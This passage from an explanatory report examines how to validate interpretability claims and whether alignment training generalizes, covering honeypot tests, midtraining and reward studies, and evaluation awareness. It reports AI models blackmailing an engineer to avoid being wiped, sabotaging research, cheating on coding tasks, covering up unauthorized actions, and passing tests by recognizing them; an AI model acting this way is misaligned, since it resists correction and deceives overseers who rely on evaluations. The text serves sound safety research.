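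The usual safeguard is to restrict the map. The strictest option allows no change of coordinates, so each variable must correspond to its own group of units. A linear map allows rotations of the coordinates, so a variable can lie along a direction that combines many units. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training had finished, by which time the model could do the task. Maps with eight nonlinear layers matched almost perfectly throughout training.

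Restricting the map assumes something about how the model stores information, and some representations do not appear to be linear. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. But testers can measure how much a particular choice matters by running the same search on an untrained network of the same design. If the match is perfect there too, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the match is no evidence that training produced the mechanism.

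### Two inputs that are always equal

Even a simple, fixed mapping can give a misleading answer. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2, that always have the same value. An arrangement that fits its formulas is the following, where each arrow copies a value:

- X1 → X3 → X5, where X5 is the output
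- X2 → X4, which leads nowhere

The output comes from X1. If a researcher proposes a simpler explanation, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, and matches Y1 to X2, Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, they wrongly identify X2 as the source of the output.

The explanation still passes the usual causal test. If both inputs are 0 and the researcher sets Y2 to 1, the explanation predicts the values 0, 1, 1 for Y1, Y2 and Y3. The corresponding intervention in the model sets X3 to 1, which gives X2 = 0, X3 = 1 and X5 = 1, as predicted. The explanation also correctly predicts the results of the other interventions on the middle variable, because X1 and X2 are equal in every case the test covers. It fails only on an input like X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, where it predicts an output of 0 and the model outputs 1.

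One reader replied that explanations should state the conditions under which they hold, in this case that X1 equals X2. The post's author answered that this would make the predictions correct but not the explanation, since X2 still wouldn't be the cause. Another reader pointed out that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. Both replies are reasonable, and the puzzle does not show that interventions are useless. The puzzle has the same structure as the bracket strings on which counting and nesting agree, and the same solution, which is to change one input without changing the other.

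This can fail when a model has backups. Suppose instead that the output is 1 if either input is 1, and both are 1. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of methods that change one thing and look for a difference. Changing both inputs together would reveal the effect, but the number of combinations grows quickly in a real network.

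### Right answers through unused pathways

An intervention that makes two normally equal values differ can also put a model into a state it never reaches on its own. This may activate parts of the network that play no role in normal runs. If those parts happen to produce the predicted answer, the researcher will credit the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, published in September, measured how well researchers can detect this. They planted extra pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject or a pronoun that matched a person's gender. Each planted unit received a signal from the network and stayed off until that signal exceeded a threshold:

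activation = max(0, signal − threshold)

Liu and Chen set the threshold above the highest signal on any of their test prompts, so the pathways did nothing in normal runs, but an intervention could still push the signal past the threshold. To test whether a successful intervention had depended on a planted pathway, they switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed.

On the pronoun task, checking whether the altered activations looked normal did worse than chance at distinguishing genuine successes from interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On two common measures of distance, the planted-pathway successes tended to look more normal than the genuine ones, probably because a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while genuine successes often required larger changes.

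Liu and Chen's own check looks at later layers. It forces each later unit to stay within the range it covers in normal runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears:

score = (preference before − preference after) / typical preference in normal runs

Suppose the model's preference for "she" over "he" is 4 points after an intervention, but only 1 point when the later units are held within their normal ranges. If a typical preference is 2 points, the score is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A score above 1 means activity outside the normal ranges accounted for more points than a typical preference.

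The last column of the table shows how well this check ranks wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Kind of pathway | How it affects the answer | Performance of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that are off in every normal run | 0.83–1.00 |
| Hijacked | Extra input to one existing unit | 0.87–0.99 |
| Distributed | Extra input to 64 existing units | 0.82–0.96 |
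| In-range | Extra input to 128 existing units, each kept within its normal range | 0.39–0.94 |

With a cutoff of 1, the check caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes from the first three kinds, depending on the model and task, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. This difference is partly due to the check's design. It flags single units outside their normal ranges, which the first three kinds produce, while in-range pathways produce only an unusual combination of normal values. A version that compares whole patterns of activity with those from similar normal runs did better on some models, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no method was reliably better than chance.

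Searching for an intervention makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the first three kinds of pathway, most of the effect came from the planted pathways in 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task. These searches were linear and used a single direction, so restricting the map does not prevent this error. On verb agreement, where the normal signal is strong, the share of such successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, but Liu and Chen tried this only on GPT-2.

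Planted pathways can't show how often such pathways arise naturally. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had a score above 1. This suggests that pathways that push single units out of range are rare, but given the 2.6% detection rate, it is almost no evidence about in-range ones. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and Chen barred from using the direction DAS had found or the main directions of variation in the activations. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement had a score above 1. They call these successes candidates because, without a planted pathway, they can't confirm that the model used the wrong mechanism.

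### Explanations that fail to predict

A more direct way to test an explanation is to use it to predict something new. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) did this with small transformers that had to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types. Researchers often explain an attention head by keeping only the main directions in its activations. Friedman and colleagues built models simplified this way and ran them alongside the originals.

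A simplified model with only four dimensions left made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

Another simplification made the head attend to a single symbol instead of spreading its attention. It matched the original on one out-of-distribution test, which used new patterns, but did slightly better on another, which nested brackets more deeply than in training. The original was right about 75% of the time on the deeper nesting, and researchers relying on the simplification would have overestimated its accuracy there.

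In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test of prediction. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE to find unexpected behavior in ordinary transcripts. For each case, an AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameter names were misleading. That explanation predicts that renaming the parameters will prevent the error.

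A second agent then sees the original transcript and one proposed edit, and estimates how likely the edit is to change the behavior. Some of these agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features, and two systems that describe activations in words. All three had helped in earlier studies of deliberately modified models. Here, none of them improved the predictions for either of the two target models or with any of the three families of predictor, despite various attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

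The agents used the tools' output, and in the coding example it helped one agent find the right cause. In other cases, the output missed the relevant information or pointed to the wrong cause, which canceled out the gains. The tools usually identified both the behavior and the relevant feature of the prompt, but the transcript already showed both. They almost never identified one as the cause of the other, so the agent had to guess.

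CHIVE tested only tools that read activations, so its results are not evidence against methods that swap or remove them. Most of its cases were also simple, such as coding mistakes, and a more elaborate behavior might leave clearer traces. Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports it publishes with its models, mostly where nobody can check the answer by rerunning an edited prompt. Those reports include claims such as that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". Karvonen and colleagues point out that this claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view, which is a claim about cause. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment supports them, and separating what a tool revealed from what a reader could see in the transcript.

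### Whether behavior should come first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers who look inside models for beliefs, desires and intentions are often looking at the wrong level. Their main example is belief. Researchers train a probe to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. If the information the probe finds is accurate, consistent, present across topics and used by the model, they treat it as a candidate belief.

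Friedman and Duede reply that a state called acceptance could pass the same tests. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not you believe it. For example, a defense lawyer may accept a client's innocence while preparing the case, without believing it. Like beliefs, accepted claims can be true, consistent and useful. Philosophers distinguish the two because beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across situations, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell which one a model has, researchers need to observe it in different situations, varying the evidence and the stakes separately.

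A similar argument comes from neuroscience. Some electric fish produce electric fields to find objects in the dark, and they adjust these fields to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers first studied this by applying electrical signals across the whole fish. When they watched fish catching prey, they realized that such broad signals came from other fish, while prey produced narrow ones. This led them to try narrow signals, and they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

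Friedman and Duede therefore want behavioral tests to come first. They ask for severe tests, in Mayo's sense, that vary a model's prompts, instructions, tools and conversation history. They doubt that work on internals will be the largest part of the answer, though they don't reject it. They also accept that behavior in one setting may not carry over to another.

Friedman and Duede make a strong case about mental states, which people define partly by how those states affect behavior across situations. Their case is weaker as a general ranking of methods. No behavioral test can distinguish tracking bracket depth from deleting pairs, and researchers who judged the taxi-route models by their routes alone got a misleading impression of the models' internal map. Friedman and Duede also note that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. The electric fish research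 supports using both behavioral and internal evidence, since researchers got the idea for the experiment from behavior and found the filter by studying the internals.

### Stating assumptions, combining methods and predicting in advance

One way to address these problems is to state exactly what a result establishes. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the set of explanations their evidence can't distinguish between. For example, if patching certain activations makes a model refuse a request, this shows that changing them is enough to cause refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the model normally refuses this way or that no other part of the network could also cause refusal.

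Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. That share depends on how readers interpret verbs like "encodes", so it measures loose wording more than false findings. Stating the assumptions would have shown readers that the method could not choose among the 45,543 explanations of the XOR circuits, though it would not have reduced their number.

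A second reply is to combine methods that could fail in different ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method that does not require a researcher to guess the algorithm. It tests whether two models work the same way by comparing how they represent the same inputs. To allow for irrelevant differences, it also generates variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task. If the models share an algorithm, each should resemble the other's variants about as closely as its own.

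One test of the method used six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count, and each algorithm had 100 variants. The method distinguished all six. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. A tester could use the method to compare a trained model with one known to run the intended algorithm, although writing such a model is rarely possible for complex tasks.

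Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the methods share an assumption. For example, two linear searches may find the same pathway even though the model doesn't use it, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent confirmations. The same is true of two test items that can be solved with the same shortcut.

Researchers can also write down their predictions before they see the results, as He and colleagues did before certifying their circuits. They also need a baseline to compare the predictions against. In CHIVE, an agent with a tool could predict well even when the tool hadn't helped, and only a comparison with agents that read the transcript alone revealed this. Writing predictions down in advance guards against selective reporting, but it can't rule out a rival explanation that makes the same predictions.

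### A checklist for mechanistic claims

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes judging every mechanistic claim on five dimensions. The last column applies the examples above to each dimension.

| Dimension | Question to ask | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores given to components match the measured effects of changing them? | The change may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
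| Completeness | How much of the behavior do these components account for? | Another circuit may account for just as much |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | A flexible mapping may succeed every time |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behavior? | Components with backups look unnecessary |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or fix the model's behavior? | Rival explanations may give the same predictions |

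Causal validity has the simplest formulas. Let M be the model's performance on the task:

necessity = 1 − M(with the components removed) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(with only these components active) / M(intact)

These scores can mislead unless they are compared with chance performance. Suppose a model scores 90% on a yes-or-no task and falls to chance, 50%, when a researcher removes a circuit. The circuit was essential, but its necessity score is only 1 − 50/90, or 0.44. A useless circuit that leaves the model guessing when tested alone would still have a sufficiency score of 50/90, or 0.56. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's scores with those of random sets of components of the same size, which would help reveal these distortions.

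They acknowledge that any cutoffs may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. The checklist has no separate item for uniqueness. All 85 XOR circuits would score perfectly on sufficiency, so a tester who uses the checklist should also search for a second explanation and report whether they found one.

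## Testing whether alignment training generalizes

Developers train AI models to behave well, then run alignment evaluations, which give a model chances to misbehave and record what it does. As with any other held-out test, a tester who wants to interpret a low rate of misbehavior has to state the intended mechanism and the other mechanisms that could produce the same result.

The intended mechanism is that the model acts well for reasons that carry over to new situations. If a model won't blackmail an engineer because it won't coerce people, it should also refuse to threaten a supplier or a journalist. Several rival mechanisms would pass some of the same tests:

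| Rival mechanism | What the model has learned | Test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a scenario type | To refuse when a situation resembles the ones in its training data | An opportunity to do a different kind of harm |
| Copying a style of answer | To write a thoughtful ethical discussion that has no effect on what it does | A task where it must act without writing the discussion first |
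| Behaving well only in chat | To be careful when talking to a user | A task where it works alone with software tools |

### Training on near-copies of the test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a case study in which models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, an AI agent learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

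In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this blackmail scenario and two others, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They call such scenarios honeypots. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often each copy misbehaved on average across the three scenarios. Anthropic had finished pretraining Sonnet 4 before it published the case study, so the model could not have memorized the scenarios from reports about them.

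The first dataset consisted of near-copies of the test. The researchers had Claude write scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or word fragments) in which the AI didn't take the opportunity. Training on these transcripts cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation starts. In the best version, they instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model trained only on the resulting answers.

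The new answers discussed ethics at greater length. In one, an AI considers falsifying performance data to win an unfair comparison with another system. It reasons that this would be deceptive and decides to object to the comparison through proper channels instead. Training on such answers reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers enlarged the dataset to 85 million tokens.

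Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons for an action than from the action alone. They got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference. But the extra instructions also made the answers more deferential and more attached to rules. The model may have picked up those attitudes, in which case the reasons may have mattered less.

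### Advice on someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the AI for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses shut down more of the network without human approval. The current limit is 10%, set after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a new limit, suggests different rules for reversible and risky measures, and says the decision should involve the operations teams and senior management.

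Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehavior on the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies did.

| Training data | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Near-copies, with ordinary refusals | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning, larger dataset | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | about 1% |
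| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

The advice result is stronger evidence for the intended mechanism because the training data are further from the test. Suppose a model has learned only to recognize situations like those in its training data. If it trained on near-copies of the honeypot test, it will pass as easily as a model with the intended mechanism would, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. If it trained only on advice, it has learned nothing about agents that read company email, and we would expect it to keep misbehaving 22% of the time. Its chance of completing 50 independent runs without misbehaving is then 0.78⁵⁰, or about 4 in a million, compared with 61% for a model that misbehaves 1% of the time.

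The same argument counts against the rival that behaves well only in chat, because the advice data were all chat and the honeypots require the model to act through tools. (In practice, repeated runs of three scenarios are not independent, so the real ratio is much smaller than these numbers suggest.)

### How far the advice really was from the test

Distance alone was not enough. The researchers also had Claude rewrite each drafted answer to fit the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this step, misbehavior was still 19% after training on the advice data, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step, which made the users' questions more realistic, raised misbehavior only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

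This complicates the comparison with the near-copies, whose answers were not rewritten. The two datasets differ in both their distance from the test and the quality of their answers. Training on near-copies with rewritten answers would show how much each difference contributed.

The advice may also resemble the test more than it appears to. The process that generated it began by giving a model a summary of the failure (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asking for principles that seemed relevant. Many of the resulting questions are about whether a good goal justifies breaking a rule or evading oversight, and so are the honeypots. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar hidden overlap, in which a new sequence of modules could compute a function the model had already learned.

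The honeypot results also reflect a selection effect. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of their datasets as one of the most important parts of the work. They kept the honeypots out of the training data but used them to compare these variants and choose among them. A drop from 22% to 1% is too large to be luck, but choosing data this way favors datasets that happen to fix these three scenarios.

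### Automated audits as a second held-out test

A developer can guard against this with a test that was not used to choose the data. One option is an automated alignment audit, in which one language model plays the users and tools in a wide range of situations and another scores the tested model's behavior. The situations cover many kinds of misbehavior, so a rule that works only on honeypots should not improve the score much.

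Kutasov and colleagues ran an older version of Anthropic's audit on their experimental models. Training on near-copies had nearly eliminated misbehavior on the honeypots but did not reduce it on the audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misaligned behavior.

A model that had learned to recognize honeypots would do well on them but no better on the audit, which is what happened with the near-copies. The researchers warn that this sort of training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

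Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on the near-copies and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which did not train on the near-copies. The released models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models provide better evidence.

Audits are even more useful when the developer is a program that optimizes test scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that improve scores on public safety benchmarks. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. Because the agents were trying to raise those scores, a high score alone would be weak evidence of real improvement. Chen and colleagues therefore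 checked the best methods on a held-out benchmark, on multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over to all three.

A good audit result doesn't certify a mechanism, because an audit records only behavior. It is evidence against rival mechanisms tied to the training scenarios, but not against broader ones that would also pass the audit. For example, a model might become cautious whenever a situation seems ethically charged, but do harm when nothing signals an ethical problem. It might also behave well because it recognizes the audit as a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized an audit as a test without mentioning it.

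The audit also doesn't rule out a model that has only learned a style of answer. After training on the advice data, one model's response to the blackmail scenario goes through five options and accepts the shutdown, on the grounds that an AI that would blackmail people to survive is the kind that ought to be shut down. The model could have learned to write good-sounding reasons like this one and to refuse blackmail as two separate habits. A tester could check by editing the reasoning partway through, or by making the model act without writing any, and seeing whether its choice changes.

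### Changing the name, and changing what the model expects

Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This points to another rival explanation, that good behavior depends on the model treating itself as Claude.

Their explanation is that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of chat, so in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction in which AIs behave badly. Two of their experiments support this. In the first, they took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were no help with the request. Models trained by reinforcement learning (training with rewards) on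 a mixture including these conversations improved faster on the honeypots. The effect was small but significant, which suggests that good behavior had depended partly on the plain chat format.

In the second, they tried to change the expectations themselves. Before any chat training, they trained a model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. With a large, carefully built dataset, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

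Some dependence on the name remained after this training. Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5.

### Stories whose effects faded

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment with less encouraging results. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining on general text and the later stages that shape a model's behavior. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose the aligned action in a fictional scenario, and the second on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action. The third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with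 no safety training.

The tests formed a rough ladder of distance from the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios.** The model that had read about aligned AIs did best and the one that had read about misaligned AIs did worst, as expected. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook, which were slightly further from the documents.
- **Seven chat evaluations.** On five, the two midtrained models got similar scores. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being.
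- **Tasks for agents**, such as coding problems that can be passed only by cheating. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

On the chat evaluations, the models midtrained on good and bad examples both did at least as well as the one with no midtraining. The model trained on bad examples is a valuable control because, without it, a researcher might have credited the improvement to stories about well-behaved AIs. Since bad examples helped about as much, OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have made the topic more prominent for the model. Kutasov and colleagues compared their stories with a baseline that had none, and say they don't know which features of the stories mattered. Testing stories about badly behaved AIs would have helped them find out.

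### Rewarding good behavior in one domain

Another group at OpenAI got much broader effects by rewarding good behavior directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had criteria for grading the answer. They replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

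The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In their hardest test of generalization, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on trait conversations about health alone. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding problems rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Recognizing a scenario type can't easily explain this, because a conversation about medication looks nothing like a programming task. In a separate control, they kept the conversations from all domains but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly, so the improvement came from what they rewarded and not just from the topics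 of the conversations.

They also looked for less welcome explanations, such as more frequent refusals. The trained model refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. But it still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations when they counted only questions that neither model refused.

The 16 evaluations built from real user traffic were used to check whether the model was just recognizing tests. The model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The smaller gain could mean that the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or that these 16 evaluations measure things that are harder to improve.

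Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may be closer to the training data than they seem. Evaluations of deception and of cheating on coding tasks, for example, may both depend on a general tendency toward honesty, which the training rewards. They see this overlap as part of their hypothesis. If a few broad traits drive many kinds of behavior, as they hope, then the overlap is the mechanism they want to find.

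Their own data give limited support to the idea that a single trait governs most aligned behavior. Across a range of OpenAI models, a typical pair of alignment evaluations had a correlation of only about 0.1. That is more than chance would produce, but such a trait should produce much stronger correlations, unless noise in the scores is hiding them.

They also tested how well the improvements withstood harmful instructions and further training. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also better resisted later training on harmful medical advice, but in that test they compared it with a model that had not yet undergone any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

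### Whether these results conflict

The two studies of documents and the study of rewards appear to disagree about whether alignment training generalizes, but they tested different kinds of training in different ways.

| | Anthropic's documents and stories | OpenAI's midtraining | OpenAI's trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reading documents | Reading documents | Rewards for good answers |
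| Amount | Up to about 350 million tokens | About 340 million tokens | 5% of reinforcement-learning data |
| Training that followed | Chat, then rewards for harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | None before the main tests |
| Comparison models | No documents | No documents; documents about misaligned AIs | Usual data; same conversations with other rewards |
| Result on distant tests | Less blackmail; better audit scores | Less blackmail; no consistent effect elsewhere | Better scores on most evaluations |

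Both document studies found less blackmail in scenarios based on the same 2025 case study. Anyone who tested only for blackmail would have thought the studies agreed, but their results differed elsewhere. The amount of text doesn't explain the difference, since the largest datasets were about the same size. A lack of reasons in the documents doesn't clearly explain it either, because OpenAI's documents also described why the AI avoided the other action.

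The later training is a more likely cause. After training on its documents, Anthropic rewarded the model for harmless behavior, which could build on what the model had read. OpenAI followed its documents with training on mathematics and code, which didn't reward the model for behaving like the AIs in the stories. The documents also differed. Anthropic's covered its whole constitution in many formats, while OpenAI's all described an AI making a choice in a fictional scenario.

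The two OpenAI studies can be compared more directly because they share some tests, including the impossible coding problems. Stories about aligned AIs had no clear effect on tasks like these, but rewards for good conversations about health had a large effect. The studies used different models, so the comparison only suggests that rewarding good behavior during reinforcement learning changes a model more than describing good behavior beforehand. An experiment could test this by giving copies of the same model documents, rewards or both, followed by the same later training.

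### A less optimistic assessment from Anthropic

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's reason was that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's claim is compatible with the advice experiments, which come from the same company. Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and concentrated on those that generalized best. Their first attempt, with 10,000 near-copies of the test, had little effect even on scenarios very similar to its training data. A developer who uses a new dataset should therefore expect narrow effects until distant tests show otherwise, which in Bayesian terms means the prior odds favor the rival explanations.

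Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Several of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which is very similar to what the honeypots test for.

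By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved on the honeypots. The models in these incidents had therefore probably received this training too, yet the problem persisted in a setting that the honeypots did not cover. The training may still have had some effect outside the tests, because a model without it might have behaved worse in the same situations.

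## When a model can recognize the test or hide its objective

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that uses this ability to decide how to behave can pass an alignment evaluation without behaving well anywhere else.

Recognizing the test differs from an ordinary shortcut because the test itself supplies the cue. An agent that has learned to run to the right in CoinRun fails when someone moves the coin. But if a model behaves well because it recognizes tests, a new test scenario reveals this only if the model mistakes the scenario for real use.

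Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations that it takes to be real, and never in a situation that it recognizes as a test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing depends heavily on how many of them it recognizes:

| Share of tests recognized | Misbehavior rate in tests | Chance of passing 100 tests | Tests needed to bring the chance of passing below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
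| 90% | 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 82% | 1,497 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

Making the tests harder to recognize can therefore help far more than running more of them.

### A theorem about recognizable tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem formally, using these definitions:

- An **evaluation regime**, E, is a finite testing procedure. It can produce only a limited set of histories, which are sequences of messages and actions.
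- An **alignment hypothesis**, θ, specifies how the model behaves in every possible history. It gives the probability π(a | h, z) of each action a after history h, when the model has also received a signal z.
- The **signal** is anything the model can observe that correlates with testing, such as the format of a prompt. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on such a signal, whether or not it has any concept of a test.
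- Two hypotheses are **indistinguishable** under E if every possible set of test results has the same probability under both.

The theorem assumes that the tester sees behavior only in histories that E can produce, that behavior depends on the signal in some of the hypotheses under consideration, and that two of the hypotheses predict the same behavior throughout the test but different behavior somewhere outside it. Under these assumptions, no test using E can tell those two hypotheses apart.

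The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's actions, averaged over the signals the model might receive. The tester follows the same procedure under both hypotheses, and each of the model's actions during the test has the same probability under both. Every transcript is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

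Much of this conclusion follows from the assumption that two hypotheses agree on every test item. The same proof works for the NESTED bracket rule and a version of it that makes an exception for one untested string, though neither rule involves recognizing a test. Evaluation awareness gives a reason to expect that adding test items won't help, since the new items may carry the signal too. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it treats E as fixed.

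The theorem also shows only that such rivals exist, not how often training produces them. Santos-Grueiro argues that training doesn't reliably exclude them, and demonstrates this by fine-tuning a small language model to switch between two harmless behaviors depending on whether its context announced an evaluation. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a model when someone tries to make one, but not how likely that is when nobody tries. The learned behavior was also fragile. The model responded as intended every time with the familiar wording, but only 15.9% of the time when Santos-Grueiro reworded the context.

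In a simulated example, agents cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails always line the bridge in the test, but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shorter route when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in the test and 0.024% in deployment, while the second failed 0.008% of the time in the test and 48.4% in deployment. A tester who suspected the guardrails could remove them from some layouts, as with any ordinary shortcut feature, but the problem is harder when testers don't know what gives the test away.

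Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can change between testing and deployment:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of behavior between tests and deployment. I is the information (in natural-log units) that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, if the two are equally common. For example, suppose the model's only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is right 60% of the time. That signal carries about 0.02 units, so V is at most 0.2, and the misbehavior rate in deployment can be at most 20 percentage points higher than in the test. If the signal is right only 51% of the time, the limit is 2 points.

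This limit may be more useful than the theorem, because testers can try to measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. Their measurement has to cover everything the model observes, including the task. An AI office assistant would rarely have a chance to blackmail an engineer in real use, so it may recognize a test from that opportunity alone.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

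Researchers can check whether recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by weakening that recognition and running the same test again. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes an experiment on this question.

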